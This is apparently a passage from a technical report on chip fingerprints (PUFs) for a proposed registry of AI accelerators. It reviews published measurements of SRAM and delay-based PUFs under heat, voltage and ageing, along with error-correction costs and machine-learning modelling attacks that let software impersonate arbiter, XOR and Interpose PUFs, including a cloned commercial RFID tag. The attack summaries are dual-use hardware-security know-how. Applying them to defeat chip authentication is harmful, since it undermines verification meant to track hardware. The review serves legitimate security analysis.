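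They reported this uncertainty as *entropy*, which is the average uncertainty, and *min-entropy*, which measures how well an attacker does by always making the best guess. Both equal one bit for a fair coin. If an attacker can guess a bit correctly 90 percent of the time, its entropy is about 0.47 bits and its min-entropy is about 0.15 bits.

The table combines the compression results from the paper with the summary figures in the *PUFs* slides. All figures are percentages, and the ideal is 100 for every measure except the error rate.

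| PUF type | Average error rate, all conditions | Entropy | Min-entropy | Size after compression at −40 / 25 / 85 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRAM | under 7 | over 80 | over 80 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| Ring oscillator | under 6 | about 75 | under 2 | 77 / 77 / 77 |
| Arbiter | under 6 | under 1 | under 1 | not measured / 51 / not measured |
| Flip-flop | under 15 | varies with temperature | varies with temperature | 77 / 87 / 98 |
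| Latch | under 15 | varies with temperature | varies with temperature | 84 / 70 / 53 |

A min-entropy above 80 percent means that even an attacker who knows a cell's four neighbours guesses its value correctly less than 58 percent of the time. By contrast, the arbiter PUF's responses compress only to about half their size, but an attacker who knows the responses to similar challenges can predict them almost perfectly.

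The ring oscillator's average is respectable, but some of its responses can be predicted with near certainty, partly because some comparisons follow from others. If loop A is faster than loop B, and B is faster than C, then A must be faster than C, so the third comparison adds no information. The 256 loops can be ranked in a limited number of orders, so the 32,640 responses contain at most about 1,684 bits of information.

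Katzenbeisser and colleagues concluded that the SRAM and ring oscillator PUFs had almost all the properties they wanted, though the ring oscillator's low min-entropy could be a problem in some applications. They advised careful thought before using arbiter PUFs where unpredictability matters. They also warned that an attacker could cool a chip to make the responses of its flip-flop and latch PUFs easier to guess. The compression figures support this for flip-flops, but the latch responses became more regular when heated, so a designer would have to consider both heating and cooling.

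The paper also calls all five types stable enough for practical use, while the slides call the 15 percent error rate of flip-flops and latches impractical for some applications. Both can be right, since practicality depends on how much error correction a designer can include.

### Stable but guessable, unpredictable but unstable

A fingerprint must be stable, meaning that the chip gives the same response as it did before, and unpredictable, meaning that nobody can work out that response from other chips or from the same chip's other responses. A circuit that always returned 0 would be useless as a fingerprint despite being perfectly stable, and so would an unpredictable circuit that returned a random bit at every reading.

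The arbiter PUF is a real example of the first kind. Its responses are repeatable because the delays of its 64 stages add up to nearly the same total each time. But two challenges that differ only in the last bit send the signals along the same paths through the first 63 stages, so anyone who knows one response can guess the other with high probability. This additive structure also makes arbiter PUFs vulnerable to machine-learning attacks.

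At 85 °C, compression barely shortened the responses of flip-flop PUFs, and responses from two different PUFs differed in half their bits, which is ideal. But the responses also differed much more from those enrolled at 25 °C.

The researchers suspected that temperature affected some PUF types less because their designs are symmetric. An arbiter PUF has two matching paths, a ring oscillator PUF compares two matching loops, and an SRAM cell has two matching halves, so a change that affects both sides equally mostly cancels out. The flip-flops and latches came from TSMC's library of standard parts, which probably lack this symmetry. The researchers couldn't confirm this because they couldn't see the library's internal drawings.

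### What heat and voltage do to a memory cell

The start-up value of an SRAM cell depends on which of its two inverters carries more current as the supply voltage rises. *Reliability Analysis of FinFET-Based SRAM PUFs* (Masoumian, Selimis and colleagues, 2022) describes two effects of heat on that current. Heat lowers the voltage at which a transistor switches on, which tends to increase the current, but it also makes charge move less freely through the transistor, which tends to reduce it.

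Heat changes a cell's two inverters by slightly different amounts. This can reverse the value of a nearly balanced cell, but in a badly mismatched cell the stronger inverter remains stronger and the value doesn't change. Heat also increases electrical noise, which makes balanced cells even less predictable, but it can enlarge the mismatch between transistors, which makes other cells more stable. In the simulations and measurements, these effects roughly cancelled.

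The supply voltage matters less because both inverters share it and the cell settles while the voltage is still rising. The speed of the rise can matter more than the final voltage.

When a registry rereads a chip, errors depend mainly on how much the temperature differs from the temperature at enrolment. Zeinzinger, Langer and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Comparative Analysis of SRAM PUF Temperature Susceptibility on Embedded Systems*, using two closely related microcontrollers, the small processors that run appliances and machinery. They enrolled 14 boards of each model at 25 °C and read them again at 10, 25 and 50 °C.

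The first model had average error rates of 5.3, 3.9 and 5.4 percent at the three temperatures, and the second had 6.8, 4.2 and 7.7 percent. The worst reading from the second model, at 50 °C, had 11.4 percent of its bits wrong. Most of the error was present without a change in temperature, and 25 degrees of warming added 1.5 percentage points for the first model and 3.5 for the second. Both models belong to the same product family and 90 nm generation, which suggests that results from one chip model are a poor guide to another, even a closely related one.

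### The price of error correction

A chip that derives a key from its fingerprint pays for error correction with extra cells and helper data. Masoumian and colleagues worked out the cost of a 128-bit key for SRAM with a 12 percent error rate. Their scheme works in two layers:

1. The chip reads 992 cells in 31 groups of 32.
2. In each group, after applying the helper data, it finds the closest of 64 valid patterns. This turns 32 unreliable bits into 6 more reliable ones.
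3. The 31 six-bit results contain only 22 results' worth of information, and the rest is redundancy. The chip can discard the five groups it trusts least and still correct two others that are wrong.
4. The 22 corrected results give 132 bits, enough for the key.

In simulation, the key was wrong about once in a billion attempts. Each key bit needs nearly eight cells, and there are about as many bits of helper data as cells. That is 124 bytes of memory, a trivial amount for an accelerator.

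Error correction reduces the number of bits that are guaranteed to stay secret. A code that encodes 132 bits of information in 992 cells can reveal up to 860 bits through its helper data. If every cell were perfectly unpredictable, 132 secret bits would remain. If each cell held only 94 percent of a bit, the upper limit that Maes estimated for SRAM, the cells would contain about 932 bits in total and only 72 would be guaranteed to remain secret. Below about 87 percent, the helper data could in the worst case reveal the entire secret, and adding more cells of the same quality wouldn't help. Designers can use a more efficient code or first remove the bias from the responses, but both require better data about the memory.

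Errors also bunch together. *DUFT* (2026), which proposes a way to authenticate devices by their SRAM, tested a memory chip and a microcontroller at varying voltages and extreme temperatures. The number of unstable bits varied so much between 96-bit blocks that error correction based on the average rate would have been much too weak. Min-entropy was only 0.41 to 0.45 bits per cell. The paper plausibly attributes this to a poor sample of chips with shared variations, but a registrar who planned to derive keys would want to rule out low entropy in the SRAM itself.

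Skipping unstable cells also reduces the amount of error correction needed. Kudva, Sinangil and Tell (2024), three researchers at Nvidia, built a special-purpose 5 nm circuit that finds these cells itself. It disturbs each cell slightly and excludes any whose output changes, because such a cell is also likely to change with temperature, voltage or age. They wanted to limit error correction because the correcting circuit and its helper data, which this design keeps in fuses, grow faster than the error rate. Nvidia cannot add a circuit like this to accelerators it has already sold.

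### Measurements on newer chips

Since about 2012 the leading manufacturers have moved to FinFETs, transistors whose channel stands up from the silicon like a fin, so results from flat 65 nm transistors may not carry over. Masoumian and colleagues measured SRAM in three commercial FinFET chips. The highest error rates were 14 percent in a 16 nm Nvidia chip from the Jetson TX2, a small computer for robots and cameras, 10 percent in a 14 nm NXP chip, and 11 percent in a 7 nm Xilinx chip. For comparison, they cite an earlier study that found error rates of up to 28 percent in flat 40 nm transistors.

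These results support the fingerprints' stability, with some reservations. The lead researcher and several colleagues worked for Intrinsic ID. The team took only ten measurements per temperature on the Nvidia and NXP chips, compared with a hundred on the Xilinx chip, and for safety reasons did not test the Xilinx chip below freezing.

A later study, *Modeling and Analysis of SRAM PUF Bias Patterns* (Masoumian, Maes and colleagues, 2023), found striped patterns that made the chips' start-up values more predictable. On the 7 nm chip, groups of 32 columns were biased alternately towards 1 and towards 0, and the bias grew as the chip warmed from 0 to 45 °C. The 14 nm chip had stripes 64 columns wide, but its bias levelled off above about 15 °C.

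Their explanation is that the two halves of each cell draw power through different wires with slightly different resistance. One half therefore starts a little later, and heat increases the delay. Chip designers usually lay out neighbouring cells as mirror images to save space, which would explain why the lean alternates. Simulations with unequal wires reproduced the general trend, though not the exact numbers. In the simulations, the lean was also stronger when the power came on faster.

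In both chips, the lean reached about 56 percent in favour of one value. At that level two chips still differ on about 49 percent of their bits, so an inspector comparing fingerprints with a registry could tell them apart almost as easily as before. The stripe can be a serious problem for a chip that turns its fingerprint into a key, because someone who knows the pattern can guess each bit correctly 56 percent of the time. That leaves a min-entropy of about 0.84 bits per cell, below the 0.87 at which the 992-cell scheme stops guaranteeing any secret.

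The most advanced process with published results is TSMC's 3 nm. *Enhancing Chip Security With Physical Unclonable Functions And Self-Destruction*, Hunt-Schroeder's 2025 dissertation at the University of Vermont, covers PUFs on 12, 5 and 3 nm test chips. After selecting the stable cells under a single test condition, Hunt-Schroeder measured no errors in the best case. These too were purpose-built circuits, so the results show what a manufacturer could add to a future accelerator, not how well the ordinary memory in an existing one would work as a fingerprint.

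### From test chips to accelerators

None of these measurements comes from a data-centre accelerator. Nvidia's H100 is made on a 5 nm-generation TSMC process, but the published 5 nm and 3 nm results come from purpose-built PUFs, and the nearest evidence on ordinary memory is from the 7 nm Xilinx chip. The Nvidia chip in the 2022 study is a low-power part, whereas accelerators use transistors built for speed. Masoumian and colleagues simulated both kinds and found error rates of 1 to 3 percent for high-performance memory, against 6 to 12 percent for low-power memory. If real chips behave the same way, accelerators could have more reliable fingerprints than the chips tested so far. But the simulation reused the low-power noise settings for the high-performance design, and the researchers had no high-performance chips to check it against.

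Synopsys' *SRAM PUF*, a vendor's product page, reports an average error rate below about 15 percent from −55 to 150 °C, which is wide enough to cover a hot accelerator. But an SRAM fingerprint depends on the chip's temperature when it powers up, so the effects of temperature are harder to compare than the published ranges suggest. An accelerator that has been off overnight is close to room temperature, while one that restarts in the middle of a job is hot. A registry could probably avoid most of this variation by requiring a cold start for both enrolment and later readings.

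Ring oscillators are different because a chip can read them while it works. Two loops on different parts of a large, busy processor could be at noticeably different temperatures, which would undermine the cancellation that keeps the readings stable. The 96-chip study imitated a working processor with an encryption circuit that was tiny compared with an accelerator.

The sample was also small for the purpose. The 384 SRAM PUFs on the 96 chips, all from a single production run, form about 73,500 pairs. A registry of ten million accelerators would contain about 700 million times as many pairs, with chips from several years of production and possibly more than one factory.

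The 96-chip study also compared each chip only with recent measurements of the same chip. The researchers left ageing tests for later work, but an accelerator may run hot for years between enrolment and inspection.

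## Two years of ageing tests on 16 boards

Transistors change slowly as a chip runs. In memory cells the main cause is *bias temperature instability*. While a transistor is switched on, charge-trapping defects form at its insulating layer, and the voltage needed to switch it on gradually rises. Heat and a higher supply voltage speed up this drift, which partly reverses when the power goes off. Bias temperature instability mostly affects PMOS transistors, the kind that connects each side of an SRAM cell to the power supply.

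Suppose a cell's left PMOS transistor switches on at 400 millivolts and its right one at 410. The left one usually switches on first at power-up, so the cell starts as 1. While the cell stores that 1, the left transistor stays on and ages, and the right one stays off and ages much less. If ageing raises the left transistor's switch-on voltage by 8 millivolts, the gap shrinks from 10 millivolts to 2, and electrical noise can decide the next start-up value. If ageing raises it by 15, the cell will tend to start as 0. Storing its usual start-up value for a long time therefore makes a cell less likely to start with that value again. Storing the opposite value ages the right transistor instead, which widens the gap.

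Switching causes a different kind of wear, *hot-carrier injection*, in which fast-moving charges lodge in the insulating layer. This damage is mostly permanent.

### The two-year test

Most studies of this drift rely on simulation, or on chips that researchers deliberately overheat or run at too high a voltage. In *Long-term Continuous Assessment of SRAM PUF and Source of Random Numbers*, Wang, Selimis and colleagues (2020) let chips age at room temperature and normal voltage for two years. They used 16 Arduino Leonardos, cheap boards with a small microcontroller that has 2.5 kilobytes of SRAM. From February 2017 to February 2019, the test rig repeatedly switched each board on for 3.8 seconds and off for 1.6, and recorded the start-up values of the first kilobyte each time. That gave about 11 million readings per board and 175 million in all.

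Every month, the researchers compared 1,000 consecutive readings from each board with a reference, the board's first reading. The average bit error rate rose from 2.49 percent to 2.97 percent. The paper's abstract gives the relative increase, 19.3 percent, but the absolute increase was less than half a percentage point. Of the 8,192 bits in the kilobyte, about 204 differed from the reference at the start and about 243 at the end. The highest rate on any board rose from 2.72 to 3.25 percent. In a 256-bit fingerprint with a threshold of 64 wrong bits, the average would rise from about six wrong bits to about eight.

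The errors grew faster in the first year than in the second. The paper attributes this to the wear partly limiting itself. Once a cell has lost its preference, it sometimes starts up the other way, which ages its other side and restores some of the gap.

The boards were as easy to tell apart at the end of the test as at the start, with an average between-chip distance of 46.8 percent both times. The memory started with 62.7 percent of its cells at 1, and an overall bias of that size would by itself lower the distance from 50 percent to 46.8 percent. Ageing did not change the bias.

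All four researchers worked for Intrinsic ID, the PUF vendor that also took part in the 96-chip study. The test design favoured a finding of mild ageing because the boards never got hot and were off 30 percent of the time, which gave reversible wear a chance to recover.

In *PUF for the Commons*, university researchers Kietzmann, Schmidt and Wählisch studied a much larger group of 708 small networked devices that had aged naturally in a testbed where outside researchers run experiments. They read the devices' SRAM and found wear at particular memory addresses, which they linked to the software that had run on the devices. Ageing therefore depends on what a chip has stored as well as how long it has run.

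### What accelerated tests assume

Few researchers can wait two years, so most raise the temperature or the supply voltage and convert the time under stress into an equivalent time in normal use. Masoumian, Maes and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Analysis of Aging Impact on SRAM PUFs*, use this formula for the acceleration factor AF, the number of hours of normal use that one hour of stress represents:

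AF = (Vₛ / V₀)^(α/n) · exp[(E / k) · (1/Tₛ − 1/T₀) · (1/n)]

Vₛ and Tₛ are the voltage and temperature under stress, V₀ and T₀ are the normal ones, and k is Boltzmann's constant, with temperatures in kelvin. The constants α = 3.5, n = 0.25 and E = −0.02 electronvolts describe how the transistors respond. At normal voltage, going from 25 to 75 °C gives a factor of 1.56. Raising the voltage by 10 percent at the same temperature would give 1.1¹⁴, or about 3.8, so in this formula voltage matters much more than temperature.

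The conversion assumes that stress speeds up normal wear without causing other kinds of wear, and that the constants fit the chip under test. Because n is small, small errors in the constants cause large errors in the result. If the true value of E were twice as large, the factor of 1.56 would become 2.4. The memory also has to hold realistic data during the test, since the drift depends on the data stored.

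The measured error rate can depend on when researchers take the reading. In *Reliability improvement of SRAM PUFs based on a detailed experimental study*, Santana-Andreo, Saraza-Canflanca and colleagues (2024) stressed 832 cells on a 65 nm chip at 2.5 volts, about twice the normal 1.2, for 10,000 seconds (under three hours), with each cell holding its preferred value throughout. The average error rate rose from 0.78 to 7.93 percent, then fell to 5.50 percent after a day and a half without power, and was still 5.33 percent after two weeks.

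Individual cells behaved very differently. Several switched from always starting as one value to always starting as the other, while a few unstable cells became stable. Ageing is therefore harder to deal with than noise. An inspector can average out noise by reading a chip many times, but a cell that has flipped gives the same wrong value every time.

An earlier accelerated test on 65 nm chips found that errors rose from 5.3 to 7.2 percent over the equivalent of two years, a relative increase of 36 percent. Wang and colleagues found an increase of only 19.3 percent and took the gap as evidence that accelerated tests overstate ageing. They may be right, but the two tests used different chips, and differences in the memory itself could explain some of the gap. Settling the question would require ageing the same chip model both ways.

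### Ageing in FinFET memory

FinFETs appear to age faster than the older planar (flat) transistors. *SRAM PUF Quality and Reliability Comparison* (2017), by Narasimham and colleagues, compared 28 nm planar memory with 16 nm FinFET memory. The FinFET memory was initially the better PUF, but ageing degraded it more. The unstable bits that ageing added were still a fairly small share of the total.

Masoumian and colleagues tested 14 nm FinFET memory on two commercial boards, keeping it at 75 °C and normal voltage for 18 weeks. By their formula, this equals about half a year of use at 25 °C. The error rate started at 4 to 6 percent and stayed below 13 percent, rising by about 1 to 1.2 percentage points a month. Four of the seven researchers worked for Synopsys, which sells SRAM PUFs, so this less favourable result is unlikely to reflect bias against the technology.

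The paper compares this monthly rise with 0.74 percent a month in the two-year Arduino test. But the Arduino figure is a relative increase. The Arduino boards got worse by only about 0.02 percentage points a month, so the two tests differ far more than this comparison suggests.

The paper also extends its monthly figure to three years, which gives a rise of at least 36 points. A three-year-old chip would then differ from its own record on more than 40 percent of its bits, almost as many as an unrelated chip would. This estimate is probably too high, because this kind of drift slows down. In the standard model, the shift in a transistor's switching voltage grows with the fourth root of time, so doubling the shift takes 16 times as long. On that basis, a rise of 7 points in half a year would become roughly 11 points in three years. The researchers' own simulation, which covers about three years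 and requires correcting errors in 17.5 percent of cells, fits this lower estimate better.

At an error rate of 17.5 percent, a 256-bit fingerprint with a threshold of 64 would wrongly fail about one check in a thousand. That is tolerable if a failure leads to a follow-up check, but reading the fingerprint at a different temperature than at enrolment would add errors.

| Test | Memory | How it aged | Error rate before | Error rate after |
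|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Arduino microcontroller | Two years at room temperature and normal voltage | 2.49% | 2.97% |
| Earlier accelerated test | 65 nm | Stress equivalent to two years | 5.3% | 7.2% |
| Santana-Andreo and colleagues | 65 nm | 10,000 seconds at about twice normal voltage | 0.78% | 7.93%, then 5.33% after two weeks off |
| Masoumian and colleagues | 14 nm FinFET | 18 weeks at 75 °C, equivalent to half a year | 4 to 6% | below 13% |

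The starting rates are not strictly comparable. The Arduino test used a single noisy reading as its reference, while the 832-cell test used the most common value over many readings, which gives fewer errors.

### Delay-based PUFs and switching

Arbiter and ring oscillator PUFs compare the speeds of signals, so anything that slows one path more than the other can change a response. In *Impact of Aging on the Reliability of Delay PUFs*, Karimi, Danger and Guilley (2018) studied how the effect of ageing on responses depends on *switching activity*, the share of time the circuit's signals are changing. They tested arbiter PUFs and *loop PUFs*. A loop PUF times a single oscillating loop under each of two opposite settings, and its response records which run was faster.

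Errors caused by the delay paths started at a rate of 1 percent. After 20 months of simulated use at 45 °C, that rate had risen by about 30 percent in relative terms with constant switching and by about 17 percent with no switching. The arbiter, the small latch that decides which signal arrived first, reached an error rate of about 10 percent with constant switching, 11 times its rate with no switching.

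The researchers then ran real 65 nm chips for 100 days at 85 °C and 2.0 volts instead of the normal 1.2. The delay paths degraded about 1.8 times as much under constant switching as when idle, although paths that switched only part of the time degraded slightly less than idle ones. The arbiters aged quickly in the first days and then levelled off, but their error rates hardly depended on activity. The researchers attribute this to measurement noise and to the idle circuits being close to busy parts of the chip. The experiment therefore supports the link between switching and ageing for the delay paths, but the elevenfold figure for arbiters is based only on simulation.

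The loop PUF resists ageing well because both of its measurements come from the same loop, so most of the ageing cancels. A ring oscillator PUF compares two separate loops, which can age by different amounts. Karimi and colleagues cite earlier work that found ring oscillators highly prone to ageing. They also warn that a malicious user could wear out a PUF by requesting authentication continuously. If that happened, a registry could not treat a failed match as proof that somebody had swapped the chip.

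### Remedies and what they ask of a registry

A registry could choose only the cells that are least likely to change. Repeated readings at enrolment are not enough to find them. In the 832-cell experiment, 788 cells made no errors in 400 start-ups, but 91 of those failed right after the stress. Santana-Andreo and colleagues had more success when they lowered the supply voltage and checked whether each cell kept its stored value, which tests how strongly the cell is biased towards one value. The 223 most strongly biased cells never made an error. If other chips behaved the same way, a 256-bit fingerprint would require choosing from about 950 cells, a trivial amount of memory for an accelerator.

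Wang, Singh and Guin (2022), in *A Systematic Bit Selection Method for Robust SRAM PUFs*, selected cells on three commercial memory chips by combining a low-voltage test with fast and slow power-ups. With the strictest setting, none of the selected cells changed in 1,000 start-ups, whether the researchers varied the temperature or voltage or first aged the chips for two weeks. With the loosest setting, about 4 to 6 percent of the selected cells were unstable after ageing. The ageing test was short, and it was gentle because it kept changing the stored data. Strict selection also leaves few cells. In a simulation of 500 cells, 356 passed at the loosest setting and 7 at the strictest.

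Selecting the addresses takes work at enrolment, because whoever enrols the chip has to control the memory's supply voltage, which is far easier at the factory than in an assembled server. The registry or the chip also has to keep a list of the chosen addresses for each device.

With re-enrolment, the registrar measures the chip again and replaces the old reference. This removes the errors that have built up, whatever caused them. Ali Pour, Beroulle and colleagues point out in *PUF Enrollment and Life Cycle Management* that re-enrolment requires a secure way to update the database while chips are in use. The chip must also let authorised people read its responses in the field, and an attacker who gained that access could build a copy of the database.

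An AI chip registry would also face the problem that the owners it is meant to check hold the chips. Before replacing an old record, the registrar would have to confirm that the new reading still matches it, so each chip would have to be re-enrolled before drift exceeds the margin for a match. An inspector could check the match and update the record in one visit, but would have to restart the machine to read an SRAM fingerprint. If a site went several years without a visit, the registry might no longer be able to tell an aged chip from a suspicious one.

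*On the systematic drift of physically unclonable functions due to aging* (2015) describes a problem that re-enrolment does not solve. In some designs the chip leaves error correction to a remote server and sends it information that reveals which bits have changed. Ageing errors persist from one session to the next, so an eavesdropper may be able to use them to recognise the device, which a registry would want only itself to be able to do.

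Ageing makes the fingerprint more reliable if, after each start-up, the chip writes the inverse of its enrolled response into the same cells and leaves it there. Maes and van der Leest (2014), in *Countering the effects of silicon aging on SRAM PUFs*, found in accelerated tests at 65 nm that some storage patterns made the memory more reliable over time, with no change to the circuit and no preparation before sale. The 14 nm experiment confirmed this on FinFETs, where the error rate fell by about 3 percentage points over the equivalent of six months. In the three-year simulation, the share of cells that needed correcting dropped from 17.5 to 4.5 percent.

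The registry would have to rely on the owner's machine to do this every time it starts, so the routine would probably have to be in firmware that the owner cannot change. The cells would also be unavailable for other work. The stored pattern is the exact inverse of the fingerprint, so the chip would have to block software from reading those cells if the fingerprint is meant to stay secret.

Designers can add a circuit that disconnects the arbiter of a delay-based PUF when nobody is querying it. In simulations at 80 °C, Karimi and colleagues found that this cut the arbiter's error rate after 20 months from about 24 percent to about 7 percent. The circuit adds eight transistors per response bit and could help only with future accelerators.

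### Accelerators under constant load

None of these tests used a data-centre accelerator. An accelerator may run hot for months with few restarts, so the reversible part of the wear has little time to recover. An inspector could therefore find more errors by reading the chip straight after a long job than after it has spent two weeks in a crate. In the 832-cell experiment the corresponding rates were 7.93 and 5.33 percent, but the stress was so severe that these numbers are a poor guide to the size of the difference in an accelerator.

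The workload could raise or lower the error rate. In the 14 nm test, the memory held one pattern for weeks, which is close to the worst case for a fingerprint. An accelerator constantly rewrites much of its working memory, so both sides of each cell should age more evenly, but the writing adds hot-carrier wear. Some areas may hold the same data for long periods, and thousands of accelerators running the same software could hold it at the same addresses. Their fingerprints might then drift in the same direction and become more alike, and measuring error rates alone would not reveal this.

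The main concern with ring oscillators is uneven wear across the chip. Two loops with matching layouts will age differently if one sits beside a calculation unit that runs constantly and the other beside one that is often idle. The 100-day experiment varied the activity of the PUFs themselves and did not establish how much the activity of nearby circuits affects ageing.

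## Predicting a fingerprint's answers with machine learning

Heat and wear can make a registry reject a genuine chip, while a *modelling attack* can make it accept something else in the chip's place. The attacker collects examples of a PUF's challenges and responses, then trains software to predict its responses to new challenges. Anyone who has the software can then answer an inspector's challenges without having the chip or a physical copy of it.

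The attack mainly threatens strong PUFs. Reading all 2⁶⁴ responses of a 64-stage arbiter PUF at a million per second would take more than half a million years, but the survey *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) warns that a large number of challenges doesn't make the responses unpredictable.

### Why a few numbers determine every response

Each stage of an arbiter PUF gives one of the two racing signals a small lead. These leads add up, so a single formula, the *additive delay model*, describes the whole circuit. Wisiol, Mühl and colleagues (2020), in *Splitting the Interpose PUF*, give it in this form:

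response = sign(w₁ · c₁c₂…cₙ + w₂ · c₂c₃…cₙ + … + wₙ · cₙ)

Here n is the number of stages, and cᵢ is the challenge bit for stage i, which is +1 if the stage passes the signals straight through and −1 if it swaps them. The number wᵢ is the lead that stage i adds, which can be positive or negative. Each lead is multiplied by the challenge bits from its own stage onwards, because every swap turns one signal's lead into the other's. The response is +1 or −1, depending on which signal arrives first.

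Manufacturing fixes the leads, and only the challenge changes. Suppose a three-stage PUF has leads of 4, −1 and 2 picoseconds. The challenge (+1, +1, +1) gives a total of 5, so the response is +1. The challenge (+1, −1, +1) gives −4 + 1 + 2 = −1, so the response is −1. Anyone who knows the three leads can work out all eight responses. With 64 stages, 64 numbers determine all 2⁶⁴ responses. (Many papers add one more number for a constant offset.)

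Each known response rules out some values of the leads. Fei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks*, work through a three-stage case in which an attacker has seen three responses, all +1. The attacker can then guess the response to a fourth challenge correctly a little more than 70 percent of the time, because the fourth challenge's total equals the second's plus the third's minus the first's.

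### From simulated arbiters to real ones

Rührmair, Sehnke and colleagues, in *Modeling Attacks on Physical Unclonable Functions* (2010), used machine learning to predict the responses of simulated circuits for several strong PUF designs. Rührmair, Sölter and colleagues, in *PUF Modeling Attacks on Simulated and Silicon Data* (2013), also tested ten real arbiter PUFs on FPGAs and ten on custom 45 nm chips. They collected 200,000 responses from each at a steady room temperature. They read each response five times and kept the majority value, which assumes the attacker has physical possession of the device.

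They also tested *XOR arbiter PUFs*, which send the same challenge to several arbiter PUFs and combine the outputs into one bit. This bit shows whether an odd or even number of arbiters returned 1, so an attacker never sees any single arbiter's response. The table gives the number of examples they needed for PUFs with 64 stages.

| Design | Accuracy | Examples, simulated | Examples, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
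| One arbiter | 95% | 640 | 650 |
| One arbiter | 99% | 2,555 | 6,500 |
| Four arbiters combined | 99% | 12,000 | 39,000 |
| Five arbiters combined | 99% | 80,000 | 78,000 |
| Six arbiters combined | 99% | 200,000 | not achieved, about 700,000 expected |

A model only has to predict the chip's answers about as accurately as the chip can repeat them, because a checker must tolerate the chip's own errors. Rührmair and colleagues put the consistency of a 64-stage arbiter PUF at roughly 95 percent when the temperature varies by 45 °C and the voltage by 2 percent. A model needed only 650 examples and about a tenth of a second of computing to reach that accuracy.

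Making an arbiter PUF longer adds little protection against modelling. Going from 64 to 128 stages squares the number of challenges but only about doubles the number of examples an attacker needs. Combining arbiters worked better because it made the attacker's computation much harder. Modelling the simulated six-arbiter design took 31 hours on one processor core, and the method could not model a 128-stage version.

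Other designs offered less protection. In a *feed-forward* PUF, the result of a race partway along the path sets a later stage, so the attacker doesn't know the whole challenge. The best of 40 attempts to model a simulated 64-bit version with eight such loops reached 99.5 percent accuracy with 50,000 examples. For a ring oscillator PUF with 256 oscillators, an eavesdropper who saw about 14,000 randomly chosen comparisons could predict 99 percent of the rest. An attacker who could choose the comparisons would need far fewer.

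### Cloning a commercial tag

*The Gap Between Promise and Reality* (Becker, 2015) tested commercial radio-frequency identification (RFID) tags, small chips that a reader powers and queries by radio. The sticker version cost a few cents in bulk and could mark medicines or luxury goods. Smartcard and wristband versions were suitable for payments and access control.

The tag reader sends a 64-bit challenge and gets 256 response bits back. Each bit combines four outputs of a single 64-stage arbiter PUF. Becker needed only four exchanges, or 1,024 response bits, to build a model, and collected them in 172 milliseconds. The model's accuracy was 85.8 percent, close to the 87.5 percent rate at which the tags repeated their own responses. The attack worked on all ten tags that Becker tried.

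Becker then loaded a model onto a programmable card that cost less than $25, and the tag supplier's test software accepted the card as genuine. An attacker would have to hold a reader within about 5 centimetres of a tag for a fifth of a second. Becker confirmed that a reader could reach a smartcard inside a wallet in a back pocket. The experiment covered one product with an unusually weak design. The test software was meant to distinguish real tags from fakes, but it was a demonstration tool, not a live system used by a shop or bank.

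Sellers were promising much more at the time. *Can computer chip ‘fingerprints’ help fight counterfeiting?*, a 2015 MIT News article republished by the World Economic Forum, describes tags from Verayo, an MIT spinout. It calls the manufacturing variations in chips "effectively impossible to clone" and reports that Verayo had sold more than 40 million chips since 2013. Becker doesn't name the maker of the chip in the tested tags, so the result can't be attributed to Verayo.

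The claim is right about the variations, but an impostor only needs to reproduce the responses. Verayo had reason to know this, because its cofounder and chief scientist, Srinivas Devadas, coauthored both the 2010 and 2013 papers on modelling attacks.

According to the article, a Verayo reader accepts a tag if at least 96 of 128 response bits match the record. A random guess would pass about six times in a billion. A model that predicted bits with 85.8 percent accuracy and independent errors would match about 110 bits on average and pass more than 99.9 percent of the time. Verayo used a different set of bits for each check, which stops an impostor from replaying old replies but not from predicting new ones.

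### Adding more arbiters

Becker's attack on the tags did not discredit XOR designs in general, because small ones were already known to be weak. Many researchers still believed that combining enough arbiters would make modelling impractical, since the number of examples an attacker needed seemed to grow exponentially with the number of arbiters. Becker showed that this was wrong for an attacker who also records how consistently the chip answers a repeated challenge, because that information makes it possible to model the arbiters one at a time.

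The simulated PUFs in the table have 128 stages. The second column is the share of responses that the PUF itself repeats correctly.

| Arbiters combined | PUF's own consistency | Examples | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 92.5% | 150,000 | 97.6% |
| 8 | 86.2% | 300,000 | 95.3% |
| 16 | 76.0% | 500,000 | 90.8% |
| 32 | 63.7% | 2,000,000 | 83.6% |

The model can predict the PUF's answers more accurately than the PUF can repeat them, because software has no electrical noise. A designer can't keep adding arbiters, because each one makes errors in the combined bit more likely, as the second column shows. A single wrong arbiter flips that bit. With 16 arbiters, a genuine chip would get about 61 of 256 bits wrong, just inside a threshold of 64. With 32, it would get about 93 wrong and fail.

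Becker checked the result on real hardware by combining the outputs of up to eight tags, which put 32 arbiter outputs into each response bit. With 400,000 examples, the model predicted 55.6 percent of the combined responses, barely better than chance, but the hardware itself was only 56.3 percent consistent. The models of the individual tags were about 87.5 percent accurate, so the attack had recovered the underlying circuits.

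### The Interpose PUF

Designers responded by hiding part of the challenge. In *The Interpose PUF*, Nguyen, Sahoo and colleagues (2019) proposed a design with two layers, each an XOR arbiter PUF. The first layer's one-bit response goes into the middle of the second layer's challenge, and only the second layer's response leaves the chip, so the attacker doesn't know one bit of the second layer's challenge. They tested the design in simulation and on FPGAs, and presented it as secure against the best machine-learning attacks of the time.

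Less than a year later, Wisiol and colleagues, including three of the Interpose PUF's six designers, showed how to model the two layers separately. With 64-bit challenges, the attack exceeded 95 percent accuracy on designs with up to eight arbiters in each layer, using up to 300 million examples. A design with one arbiter in the first layer and nine in the second required up to 750 million. These hardest cases took one to eight weeks on an eight-core machine.

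An owner with physical access could easily collect hundreds of millions of examples, because a PUF that answers a million challenges per second would produce 750 million responses in twelve and a half minutes. However, the attack didn't break every possible size, and the hidden bit still blocked Becker's method of exploiting inconsistent responses.

Wisiol and colleagues used only simulated data. The 2013 results on real arbiters were close to the simulated ones, which suggests that simulation is a reasonable substitute. But Aghaie and Moradi (2021), in *Inconsistency of Simulation and Practice in Delay-based Strong PUFs*, dispute that simulations of such designs match real circuits, so measured data matter.

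*Neural Network Modeling Attacks on Arbiter-PUF-Based Designs* (Wisiol, Thapaliya and colleagues, 2022) used neural networks to model XOR, feed-forward and Interpose PUFs, in simulated and measured data. Its attacks were faster than earlier ones, worked on larger designs and needed about a tenth as many examples. For XOR designs with 64-bit and 128-bit challenges, *Noise-Resilient Neural Network-Based Adversarial Attack Modeling for XOR Physical Unclonable Functions* reports 99 percent accuracy on noise-free data and at least 96 percent on noisy data.

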